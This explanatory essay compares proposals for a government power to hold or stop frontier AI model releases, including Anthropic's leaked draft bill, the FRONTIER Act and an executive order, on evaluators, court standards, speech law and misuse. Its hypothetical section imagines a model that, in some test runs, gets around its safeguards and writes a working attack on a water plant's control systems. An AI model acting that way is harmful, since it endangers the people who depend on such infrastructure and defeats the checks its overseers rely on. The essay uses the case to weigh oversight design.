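On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to do so. Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

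Critics objected first to the evaluators, who could certify themselves because Commerce would not license them or set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The draft also lets companies pay their evaluators, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. A company could not pay for a particular verdict, but it could still choose a lenient firm for the next year.

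The second objection was that a court would rarely issue the order. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm the model might do without the order. In terms of the hold test, the judge would have to count the benefit lost to delay but not the disaster that delay might prevent.

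Hashim's third objection is that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws like SB 53, but the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

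The October draft is weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for. In 2025 he wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and risk-reduction plans before a release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By June 2026 he was arguing that the government should be able to stop a release, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The draft kept strong protections but made the power very hard to use. That is understandable from a company that the government had forced to withdraw two models four months earlier, but it is a poor basis for a law meant to cover every company, including careless ones.

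Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the current federal order with three proposals for a power to stop a model.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Senate talks | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
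|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | A model judged unsafe, with no agreed test | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| Evaluator | Government agencies | In dispute | Licensed private firms, for the largest developers | Registered private firms that certify themselves |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access | Not settled | 45 days, then 90, renewable | 72 hours for evaluators to report |
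| If officials are silent | Release goes ahead | Not settled | Release goes ahead, and orders lapse | Release goes ahead |
| Who decides | The company | The government | Commerce secretary | Federal judge |
| Appeal | None needed | Federal court | Hearing, then federal court | Higher court |

As of December 2026, the order is in force and none of the three proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the House bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

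### A fault found ten days before launch

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model ten days before its launch. In three of 200 runs, the model gets around its safeguards and writes a working attack on the control systems of a water plant. The company's engineers cannot reproduce the result and suspect a mistake in the test. If the result is real, such an attack could leave thousands of people without safe water.

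Under the state laws, no official can delay the launch, though the company may have to mention the finding in its published reports.

If the company has joined the scheme under the executive order, government testers might already have the model. They could try to repeat the attack and ask the company for more time. If the company refused, officials would have to rely on an export letter, with the same doubtful legal basis and lack of procedure that caused so much trouble in June.

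The FRONTIER Act would leave the first decision to the evaluator, who would be required to tell the secretary about a risk only after concluding that it is imminent and catastrophic. More testing might settle whether it is, but might also use up the ten days. If the evaluator reaches that conclusion on the second day and reports it by the fifth, the secretary has five days to warn the company, hear its reply and issue a provisional order. That is tight but feasible, and 45 days should be enough to find out whether the fault is real. If it is not, the secretary must lift the order.

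Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator could report on the same day. The Commerce Department would then have five days to prepare its own detailed case and persuade a judge who owes it no deference, based on three runs that the company disputes. The judge would probably want better evidence, and the company could launch in the meantime. The Senate plan might produce either outcome, depending on who tests the model and what counts as unsafe.

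The difference comes from how much proof each decision-maker needs. In the earlier example of a fault that does lasting harm, a four-week delay caused a loss of 20 and the harm came to about 1,060. If the hold is certain to settle whether the fault is real, it is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 2 percent. Judges rarely stop a company from selling a product because of a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous. A law meant to catch uncertain faults therefore needs a low standard of proof for a short hold and a higher one for a long stop. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, since it requires only a preliminary finding for a provisional order and a full finding for a final order.

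### Delay and the advantage of size

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an essay for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that government review cannot keep up with products that companies replace within months. He notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft for safety. Sexton, who supports mandatory review, accepts that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act.

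The comparison with aircraft is a good argument against open-ended review but a weaker one against a hold with a fixed end, and the proposals of that kind call for holds that last weeks. Aircraft reviews take long partly because engineers have to build and fly the plane, whereas testers can start on a model the day they get it. But a deadline works only if the agency has enough staff to meet it. Otherwise it leads to rushed approvals, as the FDA's deadlines may have done.

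Castro also worries that AI companies under a pre-approval system would compete on how well they handled regulators. A large company can hire more lawyers and testers than a small one and could learn to use approval to keep rivals out. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Even $5 million a year for evaluators would be less than 0.2 percent of that spending. The exemption means that a smaller developer could release a dangerous model that no evaluator had seen, though the secretary could still suspend it.

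### Whether a model counts as speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to forbid speech in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. Castro says AI models are more like software, publishing or speech than like drugs, and that American law normally punishes harmful speech afterward. To show how required approval can slow publication, he cites former national security officials, who must submit their books for review and have complained for years about delays.

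In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that courts should consider what the code can do when they judge a rule restricting it. A model's weights are further from ordinary expression than source code is, because nobody reads them. A rule aimed at a model's ability to attack a water plant would also be easier to defend than one aimed at the opinions in its output.

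Even if a release is speech, requiring approval in advance might be constitutional with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly. Anthropic's draft fits these conditions well. The FRONTIER Act fits them less well because it could keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge could review the order. Congress could reduce the risk of the Act being struck down by letting a company go to court sooner, for example within the first two weeks.

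### Political misuse

An official who can block a release can also threaten to block it for reasons unrelated to safety. Castro gives the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. With a veto, the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases during the dispute.

Sexton draws a different conclusion from the same conflict. He asks whether officials would have acted the same way if they had received a warning about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in ability to Fable 5. Because the government already has an informal power to stop releases, he wants a law to make its use predictable. He would also rather have private evaluators or a properly funded CAISI test models than have officials judge them based on a company's relationship with the White House.

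The practical question is whether a law allowing the government to block a release would restrain officials more than it empowered them. A careful law would help by requiring officials to give reasons, show evidence and accept a time limit. The FRONTIER Act requires all three, but it gives the final decision to a cabinet secretary, whose department would also hear the first appeal. A better compromise might let the secretary alone impose a hold of two or three weeks but require a judge's approval to extend it. That would be faster than Anthropic's draft and harder to abuse than the FRONTIER Act.

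### Harm that cannot be undone

Supporters of pre-approval argue mainly that some harms cannot be undone. Just Security proposes letting regulators test a model when its developer wants to make it broadly available, and block its release if the risks are unacceptable. The government would not interfere with training or testing before then. It could enforce such a rule through the supply of advanced chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers and reach most developers through a few cloud companies.

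Castro replies that other countries will keep producing powerful models and that anyone can download the open-weight ones. American companies would bear the cost of review, while determined attackers would use other models. He would rather put the effort into fixing insecure software, which criminals exploit with or without advanced AI.

His objection is strong when a foreign open-weight model can already do the same damage, but weaker when an American model is ahead. If rivals need four months to catch up, blocking a release can give hospitals and power companies up to four months to repair the weaknesses that the model would expose. Anthropic did roughly this voluntarily with Mythos Preview. The value of a block therefore depends on the size of the lead, and an overseer should compare each model with what people can already download.

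Testing before release will also miss faults, so the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho argued that lawmakers should pair it with reports of harm afterward, according to Biometric Update. That pairing works for a served model, where someone can act on the reports, but does much less for an open-weight model. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a model already in service could count as a "substantial modification". The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model's risks, and officials could require the largest developers to get a new assessment, but the developer could publish the weights without waiting for the result.
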